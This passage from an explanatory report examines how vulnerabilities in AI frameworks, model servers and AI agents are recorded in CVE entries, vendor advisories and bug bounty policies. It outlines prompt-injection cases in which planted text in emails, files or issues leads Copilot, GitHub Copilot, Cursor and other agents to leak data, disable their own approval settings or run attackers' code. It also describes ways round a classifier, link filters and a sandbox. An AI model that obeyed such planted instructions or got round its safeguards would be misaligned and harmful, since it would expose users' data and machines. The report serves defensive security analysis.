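The severity of such a defect depends on who can supply the bad value. If a photo app passes users' pictures to a model and a malformed picture can trigger the defect, any user can attack the server. If only the person who built the model can trigger it, she may already be able to run code on the machine.

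### Files and addresses that a server does not check

Model servers and management tools have many of the same weaknesses as other web software. In path traversal, an attacker requests a file using a path that leads outside the folder the server is supposed to share. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets the server to send a request, often to an address that only the server can reach.

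Ray's dashboard, the web page and programming interface for managing a group of machines, had both kinds of flaw in 2023. Bishop Fox (2023), a security testing company, found that one function fetched any web address a visitor supplied. Its testers used this to obtain the machine's credentials from Amazon's internal cloud service. Another function, meant for reading log files, accepted any path on the machine, and the testers used it to read the private key Ray uses to log in to the other machines. Anyscale stated that Ray 2.8.1 fixed both flaws.

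Anyscale fixed the SSRF flaw in Ray, but the CVE record, CVE-2023-48023, includes the company's objection that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray belongs in a strictly controlled network. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, copied the objection along with the rest of the description into a 2026 report.

One defect in Ray also appears to have two CVE identifiers. GitLab's *CVE-2023-6020* (2023) describes a flaw that let anyone read files on the server through the dashboard's static folder, and lists 2.8.1 as the fixed version. CVE-2026-32981, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25933* (2026) reproduces, appeared on March 17, 2026, more than two years after that release, with a very similar description and the same fixed version. The summary on vuln.today's *Ray* page describes the flaw as affecting versions before 2.8.1 but also as having no patch.

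### Why these defects suit a CVE record

An outsider can reproduce most of these flaws. The record for PyTorch's compiler flaw lists the operations involved, the affected version and the fixed version, 2.7.1. A developer can build a model with those operations in 2.7.0, see it fail, and try again in 2.7.1. She doesn't need to measure the failure rate over thousands of inputs, as she would for a model that misreads road signs.

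It is also clear who has to make the repair. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-963* describes an older TensorFlow case in which part of the code passed text to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The maintainers removed the option that allowed this, announced the fix for version 2.9.0 and three earlier versions, and credited the researcher, Andey Robins. Any TensorFlow user could then check their version against the list.

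Maintainers still have to agree that a reported behavior is a defect. They often decide this in advance by publishing a threat model, which describes the attacks they try to prevent and the precautions they leave to users.

### How TensorFlow and PyTorch define a vulnerability

The table compares TensorFlow's security policy with PyTorch's *Security Policy* as PyTorch 2.6.0 included it.

| Situation | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
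|---|---|---|
| Running an untrusted model | Equivalent to running untrusted code; use a sandbox, an isolated environment | The same |
| Loading saved weights from a stranger | Hostile values can redirect file or network operations that use them | `weights_only=True` is secure "to our knowledge"; never load such files with it switched off |
| Processing untrusted data | Eight formats, including PNG, WAV and CSV, are safe; sandbox the rest | Check and filter the data, and prepare for prompt injection |
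| Connecting several machines | No authorization or encryption; internal networks only | The same |
| What does not count as a vulnerability | Problems that arise only in uses the policy discourages | Every topic in the section on using PyTorch securely |

TensorFlow's maintainers recognize memory corruption as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-quality model. They ask the reporter to demonstrate the exploit on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and to explain who could exploit the flaw and what that person would gain. The flaw in the older record, about resizing a list of tensors, might not qualify today, because its reporter would have to find a published model that passes an attacker's value to that operation. A policy change can therefore reduce the number of records without making the code safer.

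This strictness is reasonable. If loading a hostile TensorFlow model already lets its author run code, users would learn very little from a separate identifier for every operation the model could crash. For the same reason, the maintainers exclude a model that exhausts a shared server's resources, and they make the operator responsible for keeping different customers' models apart.

PyTorch's exclusion is broader and harder to apply. The recommendation to use `weights_only=True` appears in the policy's section on secure use, and under the policy no topic in that section is considered a vulnerability. A literal reading would exclude both failures of the restricted loader. But PyTorch published an advisory for CVE-2026-24747, so its maintainers evidently treat users who ignore the advice differently from users who follow it and still aren't protected. PyTorch had told users in the policy that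 the setting was safe, so the reporters had a specific claim to disprove.

The same section of PyTorch's policy covers prompt injection, models built from data of unknown origin and the recovery of sensitive training data from a model's weights. A researcher who extracts a patient's record from a model therefore cannot expect PyTorch to treat the leak as a vulnerability in the framework. This is reasonable, since the framework's developers did not choose the data, but the researcher then has to find another product to name as affected.

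Similar crashes can have quite different records. GitLab's *PyTorch* page describes a denial of service in `ctc_loss`, a function used in training, and names the patch that fixes it. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025) covers a crash in a pooling function. Both affect PyTorch 2.6.0 and require local access, but the OSV description refers to the project's security policy and notes that the vulnerability's existence "is still doubted".

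Security scanners may still flag a vulnerability after its CVE record has been rejected. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user reported that a security scanner had found a serious flaw in PyTorch's feature for connecting machines. The warning remained after the user upgraded to 2.4.1, the current version at the time. Someone replied that the likely match, CVE-2024-5480, was a rejected record. PyTorch's policy says that this feature is for internal networks and that anyone who can reach it can run code.

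### The disputed Ray record

People use Ray's dashboard to submit jobs, which are programs that run on the connected machines. In the versions Bishop Fox tested, the dashboard did not check by default who was submitting them. Anyone who could reach it over the network could run commands, delete other people's jobs and take control of every connected machine. Ray's documentation described an optional way to restrict connections, but it did not let an administrator give some people view-only access and let others run jobs.

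Bishop Fox reported the missing authentication to Anyscale on August 28, 2023, along with the SSRF and log-file flaws. During the same period, another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, sent two reports about the missing authentication to the huntr bug bounty program, which closed them because Anyscale regarded the behavior as intended. Bishop Fox's report of the same behavior led to CVE-2023-48022, which the NVD published on November 28 with MITRE as its source.

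Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) appeared two days later. The company had fixed four of the five reported problems. It considered the fifth, the lack of authentication, neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray exists to run the code that people send it, and Anyscale placed the security boundary around the whole cluster. It treated anyone who could reach the dashboard as trusted, so operators had to keep untrusted machines away from it. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it too much. It acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release.

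Anyscale's position was not unusual, since TensorFlow and PyTorch treat their own features for connecting machines in the same way. But the position depends on operators knowing about the boundary and being able to maintain it. Industry experts consulted by Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, did not know that the dashboard had an interface for submitting jobs. Oligo also found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, encouraged people to make the dashboard accept connections on every network interface. It is hard to hold users to a warning elsewhere in the documentation when this guide leads them to ignore it.

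NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) presents the claim and Anyscale's objection side by side under the label "Disputed". In MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*, the supplier, product and version fields contain only "n/a", although the description names them. The listed weakness type is SSRF, but Bishop Fox classified the flaw as missing authentication. The error probably arose because Bishop Fox's original post swapped this flaw's identifier with that of an SSRF flaw. Bishop Fox corrected the post on December 4, 2023, but the NVD page still listed SSRF after a modification in December 2025.

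#### Attacks on a feature

In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had been using the open dashboards for months. It found hundreds of compromised clusters, many of them mining cryptocurrency for the attackers. The machines also held database passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens for other AI services. The oldest evidence of an attack dated from September 5, 2023, about a week after Bishop Fox's private report and well before the CVE record was published. So publication did not start the attacks, though it could have helped operators stop them.

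Oligo argued that the dispute had made this harder. Many scanners ignored disputed records, and OSV did not list this one. OSV now has a page for it, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which gives a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and marks the record as disputed. MITRE left the dispute open in the CVE record and also lists the attacks in ATT&CK, its catalog of attackers' methods. The *ShadowRay* entry in ATT&CK dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and describes the vulnerability as unpatched.

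The attacks resumed on a larger scale. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that may have begun in September 2024 and that Lumelsky and Elbaz, of Oligo, discovered in early November 2025. The attackers used Ray's scheduling functions to spread from one machine to others. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand in their earlier research. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers, so the number of real victims must be lower. They write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", which supports part of Anyscale's argument, but the campaign also shows that calling this behavior a feature did little to protect operators.

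#### Authentication that users must switch on

Ray 2.52.0, released on November 26, 2025, added authentication by token, a secret that a user must present with each request, but the feature was off by default. The same day, VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA, published CVE-2025-34351 for the insecure default. Six days later, VulnCheck withdrew the record at the request of MITRE, acting as a top-level Root. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the assignment did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the 2023 record.

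The conflict alone could have justified the rejection, since two identifiers for one problem cause confusion. The first reason is harder to reconcile with the rules then in force, which recommended treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. It also gives the vendor's security model more weight than it had in 2023, when Anyscale's objection led to a "Disputed" label on the older record but not to its removal. The NVD hides rejected records from search results by default. The older record now includes the fact that customers can choose token authentication, but not that it is off by default.

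Anyscale accepts that running code through the dashboard can be a vulnerability when the attacker gets around a protection Ray was meant to provide. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), written on Anyscale's behalf, explains one such flaw. Ray's check to stop web pages from submitting jobs to a copy of Ray on a developer's computer was inadequate, so a developer who visited a malicious page could end up running the attacker's commands. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of vulnerabilities under attack and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

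In both cases, an outsider can run commands through the same dashboard. Anyscale could trace CVE-2025-62593 to a failed check and tell users which version fixes it, but users have to change how they run Ray to address the missing authentication. Saglam recommends the token even to people who have upgraded, and says that Anyscale is working toward making it the default.

### Software flaws that the CVE list misses

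Unsafe default settings are one gap, as Ray shows, and copied code is another. If ExampleServe's developers had copied their file loader from another project, ExampleServe would keep the old code after that project fixed it, and a scanner looking for the original project's name would miss the copy. Setup files can spread problems in the same way. Oligo found ready-made ones on GitHub that still installed versions of Ray with known flaws and left the dashboard open. Foundjem and colleagues found clusters of vulnerabilities around particular libraries and model hubs that had no effective way to track issues or pass on fixes.

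A vulnerability that is fixed silently gets no CVE record. A maintainer who receives a crash report can fix it as an ordinary bug, without asking whether an attacker could cause the crash or publishing an advisory. People who install every release still get the fix, but those who upgrade only for security reasons get no warning that they need it.

Nobody can count silent fixes from the CVE list, but developers' posts show how much they discuss security elsewhere. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected about 2.2 million posts from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Only about 1% contained explicit terms such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". A classifier trained on hand-labeled posts identified 312,868 posts, or 14%, as related to security. These discussions increased much faster than CVE reports did.

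This does not mean that 312,868 vulnerabilities are missing from the list, because several posts can concern the same defect and some discuss vulnerabilities that already have identifiers. The definition of a security issue also included accidents that make a system less trustworthy. The final test of the classifier used only 100 posts, 18 of them about security, so the 14% is a rough estimate. It still suggests that searching a project's discussions for "CVE" will miss most of what its developers say about security.

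Some flaws get a record but no response from the project. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) describes a flaw in how PyTorch 2.10.0 loads one of its model formats. The reporter told the project through a pull request (a proposed change to the code), but the project "has not reacted yet". PyTorch is an active project, and its policy asks for security reports through GitHub's private form, so the reporter may have used the wrong channel. An abandoned project may have no channel for security reports.

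Abandoned software can still get an identifier, but someone outside the project has to request one. A CNA with a wide scope can help, such as the AI security company HiddenLayer (2023), which announced that it could assign identifiers for other organizations' software if no other CNA covered it. A record for an abandoned model server would warn its users, but they would have to repair the server themselves or replace it.

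Numerical errors are the least predictable case. A framework can return a wrong number without crashing or exposing any data. If nobody can show how an attacker would benefit, the CVE definition treats this as an ordinary bug, even if the error matters a great deal to the user. Some of these errors have CVE identifiers anyway. For example, vuln.today lists CVE-2025-46152, in which a PyTorch function that shifts the bits of a number gave incorrect results for certain out-of-range arguments. The site also claims that the flaw could let attackers write outside a buffer, which would be much more serious than a wrong result.

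Another record on the site concerns dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. One version of the dropout calculation did not fully match PyTorch's ordinary version. According to the record, the flaw affects PyTorch "before 3.7.0", but the newest PyTorch package on Debian's page is 2.14.1. An administrator who took the record literally would conclude that every existing release is affected.

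Snyk's *torch@2.9.1 vulnerabilities* lists incorrect behavior that appears when a developer compiles a model with a particular pair of functions. Snyk, which sells security scanning, says that an attacker might be able to manipulate the model's outputs and that no fixed version exists. If someone had reported a similar error only as a wrong answer, it would probably have stayed in PyTorch's list of ordinary bugs, which security scanners do not check.

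## Vendor advisories for AI assistants and agents

An administrator who runs PyTorch can look up her version in the CVE list, but she has no version to look up for a hosted assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor can fix a flaw without telling anyone, and users see no change in the chat window. The public learns about the flaw only if the vendor or the researcher who found it publishes it.

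Many agents are part hosted service and part installed software. A coding agent usually gets its answers from a model on a vendor's server, but the program that edits files and runs commands is installed on the developer's computer, and she has to update it like any other software.

### Publishing when customers have nothing to install

Cloud providers used to publish a vulnerability in a hosted service only if customers had to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes the common view that customers with no update to install needed no further information. Some researchers objected. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft: We Don't Want to Zero-Day Our Customers* reported that Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of "silently" fixing one of two flaws in Azure Synapse and playing down the risk.

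In June 2024, Microsoft announced its policy of publishing CVE records for critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to act. It relied on a CVE rule covering flaws that could cause significant harm or require action by others, and stressed that the potential for significant harm is enough by itself. It expected that some customers would not want to spend time on these records, so it added a column to its Security Update Guide showing whether they need to act.

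The promise covers only flaws that Microsoft rates critical, so Microsoft's own rating helps determine whether customers hear about a flaw that it can fix alone.

The resulting advisories can be very short. Microsoft describes CVE-2026-42824, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in one sentence: "command injection" allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network. In its advisory for another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-26129, Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the problem, that users have nothing to do, and that the identifier exists for transparency. To work out whether its clients' files were at risk, a law firm that uses Copilot would still need to know how long the flaw existed and which data an attacker could reach.

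### How Microsoft rates AI vulnerabilities

Microsoft introduced its AI categories in August 2023 as part of a severity classification that gives outside researchers and Microsoft's own engineers a common basis for discussing reports. The table shows the main ratings in the November 2024 version.

| Attack | Condition | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or an altered input | Takes another user's data or acts on that user's behalf, with no click | Critical |
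| The same | The same effect, but the victim has to click at least once | Important |
| The same | Only influences what the model produces | Content-related issue |
| Poisoning during training | The model makes decisions about other users or generates content for them | Critical |
| The same | Only the attacker sees the effect | Low |
| Copying a model through its answers | The model is confidential | Critical |
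| Reconstructing training records | The data is confidential | Important |
| Learning whether a record was in the training data | The data is confidential | Moderate |
| Getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions | Any | Not in scope |

The rating for prompt injection depends on what happens after the model follows the planted text, much as in the CVE working group's early proposal. If the text changes only what the assistant writes, Microsoft assesses the problem separately under its principles for responsible AI.

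Microsoft applies the same test to evasion. Its example is an altered image that a classifier mislabels. Microsoft rates the mislabeling Critical only if it lets the attacker obtain someone's data or act on their behalf. An error that makes a door camera admit a stranger could qualify.

Microsoft's classification includes a statistical standard only for attacks that infer information about a model or its data. These count if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy", but Microsoft does not give a figure. For prompt injection, Microsoft considers how easy the attack is, but does not state a success rate.

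### EchoLeak, from an email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and adding the relevant text to the model's prompt. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this to steal an organization's data. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and its CVE identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

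*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. It begins with an email from outside the organization that contains text but no malware. Microsoft's classifier for catching instructions planted for Copilot did not recognize it. When an employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents and places both in the model's prompt. The model follows the email's instructions and puts sensitive information in its answer, in a form that makes the employee's software contact the attacker's server. Microsoft filtered links in Copilot's answers and restricted which addresses the page could contact, but researchers got past both safeguards.

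Copilot's ordinary access controls worked. It retrieved only material that the employee was allowed to read, and the outsider never logged in. The failure was inside the prompt, where nothing prevented an untrusted sender's text from directing what the model did with trusted data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" and compares it to a program with few privileges using a more privileged one to reach files it could not open itself.

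EchoLeak is a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click anything in it. Someone still has to ask Copilot a question that brings the email into its search results, but this offers little protection because asking questions is how employees normally use Copilot.

Microsoft reserved the CVE identifier on April 9, 2025, finished repairing the service in May and published the record on June 11. Customers learned of the flaw about five months after Microsoft did. Earlier notice would have helped them little, because Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. They could have stopped using Copilot, but an early announcement would also have shown attackers where to look. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*.

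Such a statement is hard for customers to check. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail account. The agent sent the stolen data from the vendor's servers, so the transfer might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring software.

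#### What the record contains

The CVE record, reproduced in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), is much less informative than the researchers' accounts. Its one-sentence description attributes the leak to "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot". The record has a dash in place of the affected version and a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. It does not name the model behind Copilot, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4.

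Microsoft seems to have had difficulty classifying one of the best-known prompt injections. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, preserves an earlier version of the record that lists CWE-77, command injection. The record now lists CWE-74, a broader category for injection of any kind. Neither version lists CWE-1427, the type for instructions hidden in a language model's input, so a search for that type would miss this vulnerability.

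Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main attack, but the attack has only one CVE identifier. The CVE rules would normally give separate identifiers to flaws that can be fixed independently, and an engineer could repair the link filter without changing the classifier. But a CNA might decide that bypassing an imperfect classifier is not a vulnerability. The record does not show which of the failures Microsoft meant to cover.

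### Two coding agents that could change their own settings

The other two cases concern coding agents that could write files in a project without the developer's approval, including files that control what the agents themselves may do.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot. Copilot normally needs the user's approval before it runs a command. Text planted in a source file or web page could make it change a setting that removed this requirement and then run the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. The researcher reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue and released a fix in August. At least two other researchers had found the same flaw.

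CVE-2025-54135 is a vulnerability in the code editor Cursor. Cursor's agent needed approval to edit certain settings files, but not to create them. One such file lists the outside tools the agent can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other programs. If that file did not exist yet, an attacker could plant text that got the agent to create it and run the attacker's code.

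The table compares the three records. Its entries for the two coding agents draw on the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) and *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025).

| | EchoLeak | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product listed as affected | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Visual Studio 2022 | Cursor |
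| Affected versions | None given | 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12 | Before 1.3.9 |
| Effect | Disclosure of information | Code runs on the developer's machine | Code runs on the developer's machine |
| Mention of prompt injection | None | Only in the web address of a linked article | In the title, and as one step in the attack |
| Score from the CNA | 9.3 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| What the user must do | Nothing | Update | Update |

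The GitHub Copilot record lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although Embrace The Red demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a separate editor. VS Code users who read the record could wrongly conclude that they don't need the update, and a scanner that relies on its product list would not warn them.

Before the company behind Cursor had posted its advisory, SC Media reported a fix in version 1.3. The later record is more precise and lists every version before 1.3.9 as vulnerable.

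### Why the record names the product

All three attacks depend on a model following instructions that its user did not give. They received identifiers because each leaked data or ran an attacker's code, effects that security teams already recognize, and because a product lacked a control that could have prevented this. Cursor's advisory, as quoted by SecurityWeek, describes an attacker combining the file-creation flaw with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability", which has no identifier in the record. After the update, Cursor's model might still follow the planted text, but the agent would have to ask before creating the file.

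Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, calls EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He considers a system dangerous when it can reach private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Developers can repair such a system by removing one of these three conditions, without waiting for a model that reliably ignores planted instructions.

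Models differ in how easily planted text can manipulate them, but the public record doesn't help users choose between them. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested attacks on Copilot's chat feature in VS Code. According to The Stack, he found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model, though he could still trick it reliably. Embrace The Red likewise found that only some models followed instructions written in invisible characters. If a vendor switches its agent to a model that is easier to manipulate, old attacks become easier, but the CVE records stay the same.

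A fix to the product can also leave another way to reach the same result. In a post that Intruder reproduces, a researcher announced in November 2025 that he had bypassed the GitHub Copilot fix. Microsoft's repair received a new identifier, CVE-2025-64660. The two records look like separate bugs, but both involve an agent that follows instructions from untrusted sources and has permission to change its environment.

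### Flaws that vendors fixed without a record

Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub could leak secret keys when they ran in GitHub Actions, a service for automating work on code. Anyone who could open an issue or propose a change could put instructions in its text. The agent would read the text during its normal work and reveal the keys. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three companies paid Guan bug bounties, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier.

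Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. It raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, paid him $100 and revised the "security considerations" in its documentation, which leaves users to manage the danger themselves. GitHub first called his finding a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, then paid him $500 in March 2026. Guan objects that people running older versions may never learn they are exposed, because vulnerability scanners have no identifier to look for. The objection is strong because these agents run inside workflows that customers set up, and some customers deliberately stay on an old version. The usual excuse for silence about a hosted service, that customers have nothing to update, therefore does not apply.

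The Next Web attributes the silence to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in agents, and notes that the available fixes are only partial. This explanation is partly right, since a vendor that has only made an attack less likely to succeed cannot honestly list a "fixed version". But an advisory can still describe a partial mitigation and list the permissions users should remove, and the Cursor record shows that a CNA can usually name a missing control.

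A second case involves the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The sandbox is supposed to let the agent contact only hosts the user has approved, but researchers found two ways around it. SecurityWeek reports that in the first, a setting meant to block all traffic allowed all of it, and that Anthropic fixed this flaw (CVE-2025-66479) in November 2025. Guan found the second and accused Anthropic of patching it silently.

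Anthropic replied that it had identified and fixed the problem before his report arrived. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, the fix appeared in a public code repository on March 27, 2026, and reached users four days later in version 2.1.88. Anthropic did not assign an identifier or mention the problem in the release notes.

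Anthropic's answer may settle who found the flaw first, but users of version 2.1.87 needed the update either way. A public code change gives users little notice, since they would have to read the repository and recognize the change's significance, and an attacker has more reason to do that. The rule that Microsoft cited for its cloud policy recommends an identifier whenever others have to act, with no exception for flaws that a vendor finds itself.

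Anthropic does sometimes assign identifiers to flaws in its agents. At the 2026 Black Hat security conference, researchers presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could exploit through a single malicious GitHub issue. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that all three companies released mitigations and that Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316 to the Claude Code flaw, which allowed remote code execution and credential theft. Guan's earlier attack had a similar outcome, so the absence of a record does not show that an agent has no such flaw.

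Cursor gave a different reason for leaving a flaw unpatched, saying it considered the issue a shared responsibility. In December 2025, the AI security company Mindgard privately reported that Cursor could run an attacker's code as soon as a developer opened a repository, with no click. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* criticizes Cursor for then going more than six months without a patch or public acknowledgment. Mindgard replied to the shared-responsibility argument that silently running code when someone opens a repository crosses a clear trust boundary, which the software should enforce.

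Cursor's argument resembles Anyscale's defense of Ray but is weaker. An operator can keep a Ray cluster on a private network. A developer often opens a repository to find out whether she can trust it, and she cannot share responsibility for a command that runs before she can inspect it.

### What a severity score leaves out

An assessor calculates a CVSS base score by choosing from short lists of options for how the attacker reaches the target, whether the attack is complex, what access it requires, whether the victim must do something, and how far the harm extends. This works well for a file loader that fails on every malformed file. But a planted instruction may work only some of the time, and none of the options records how often an attack succeeds.

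Reported success rates for these attacks vary widely. ShadowLeak succeeded in every repeated test under controlled conditions. Embrace The Red found the invisible version of its Copilot attack very unreliable, partly because the model often refused. An assessor can record this difference only by rating attack complexity "low" or "high", where "high" means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.

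For Cursor, assessors disagreed. GitHub, acting as the CNA, chose high complexity and assumed that the attacker needed some existing access. According to the change history in CVEFeed (2025), someone later added a second assessment with low complexity and no access required, which raises the score from GitHub's 8.6 to 9.8 under the standard formula. Which assessment makes sense depends on whether an attacker can count on finding a prompt injection that works.

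A low success rate for planted instructions may not protect anyone. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 20 chance of working, an attacker who sends 20 emails has about a 64% chance of at least one success, and one who sends 60 has about a 95% chance. The number of attempts an attacker can make therefore matters as much as the success rate, and with email that number is large.

The same uncertainty affects repairs. A vendor may describe a flaw as mitigated after cutting an attack's success rate from 90% to 2%, or after removing the agent's ability to send data out. Only the second change would stop an attacker who keeps trying. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that the probabilistic behavior of AI systems makes vulnerabilities harder to classify, report and fix.

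Scores also depend on where the assessor thinks the product ends. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, a Copilot vulnerability, a score of 9.3, while the NVD gave it 7.5. Both judged that the attacker needed no access and no action from the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Microsoft rated the scope "changed", meaning the harm reached beyond the vulnerable component, whereas the NVD rated it "unchanged". Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity. Changing only the scope in the NVD's assessment would raise its score to 8.6, so scope accounts for more than half of the gap. Either scope rating is defensible, because Copilot draws on mail, files and chats that also exist without it.

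What an attacker gains depends on the data and tools that each customer has connected. Intigriti, a bug bounty platform, gives the example of a shop's chatbot with a tool for looking up orders. If a prompt injection makes the chatbot return another shopper's order, CVSS can measure the loss of confidentiality. Without the tool, the same injection might only make the chatbot say something offensive. Intigriti considers CVSS unsuitable for that kind of harm and warns that the "Safety" metric in version 4.0 covers predictable human injury from a technical vulnerability, not harmful or biased output.

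An organization can adjust a CVSS score for its own circumstances only if it knows which of its connections the attack used. The EchoLeak record does not list them. A company that had connected Copilot only to a newsletter mailbox would see the same 9.3 score as one that had connected it to contracts and personnel files.

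## Bug bounties: what they accept, pay for and publish

Paying for a report does not commit a company to publishing it. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid Aonan Guan for the attacks he found on their agents, and none of them published an advisory. Bounties still affect the public record, because many researchers look for the kinds of flaws that earn money, and because bounty rules often forbid them to describe what they found.

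### How many AI vendors accept reports

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, covering nine AI categories such as code assistants and data science platforms, and left out companies that only install a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they looked for a `security.txt` file, where a website can list its security contacts, and searched the web and bounty platforms including HackerOne, Bugcrowd and huntr. They then checked the results against the company's own site.

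Piao and colleagues found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 vendors (36%), not even a security email address. Two of these companies may have closed. The search may also have missed some channels, though a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too. About a quarter of the 96 had a page describing their security practices, but the page gave no way to report a flaw.

Most of the other 168 vendors run a bug bounty (40% of the whole sample). Another 16% accept reports under published rules but do not pay, and 21 vendors give only a contact address. Ten run private programs whose scope only invited researchers can see.

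Whether a vendor has a channel for reports depends a lot on what it sells. Only 8% of the companies that provide models lacked one, compared with 68% of those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a chatbot on the open internet, though attackers used Ray's exposed dashboards for months. Software flaws in such platforms also fit easily into a CVE record, so the lack of a channel may keep reports that would have been simple to publish out of the public record.

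Only 48 vendors (18%) mention AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers searched the policies for terms from AI security glossaries and read the text around each match, which gave them 422 passages to sort by topic. Two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

A bug bounty policy that doesn't mention AI can still cover a prompt injection that exposes customers' data, because the exposure would count whatever caused it. Cursor's policy did not mention AI, but the company patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI categories to the list researchers choose from when submitting a report, so a researcher can file an AI report with a company that hasn't said whether it wants one.

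### Encouragement, silence and refusal

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. One profile, "proactive", covers the 46 that tell researchers what to do with an AI report. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Mozilla, encourage such reports and explain in some detail what they want. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and NVIDIA, mostly add AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The remaining eight do not pay for AI issues but offer an address or form for them. OpenAI was one of these eight in 2025 and has since opened a bounty for some AI safety problems.

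The largest profile, "silent", contains 115 vendors that accept security reports but have not updated their policies for AI. The other 103 are classed as "restrictive", but the label fits few of them. Seven refuse AI reports outright, as Tripadvisor does when it declares attacks on its AI systems "ineligible". The other 96 have no reporting channel at all, and most have probably not considered whether to accept AI reports. Even a refusal may not last; the Brazilian bank Nubank described reports on its language-model applications as "temporarily" out of scope.

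These counts are inexact. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports must all mention AI somewhere, which makes 53, but the study found mentions at only 48. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion that most vendors have said nothing about AI.

The vendors that mention AI also tend to have better policies. About two-thirds of their policies offer some form of safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of the policies that do not mention AI. Policies that mention AI are also about twice as likely to commit to a timetable for responding. Mentioning AI probably didn't cause this, since companies with experienced security teams write fuller policies, and those teams are more likely to have received AI reports already.

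### Which attacks the policies name

The study found 140 policy statements that put a type of AI vulnerability in or out of scope. The table gives the counts for the main types.

| Type of vulnerability | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 4 | 1 |
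| Inference | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

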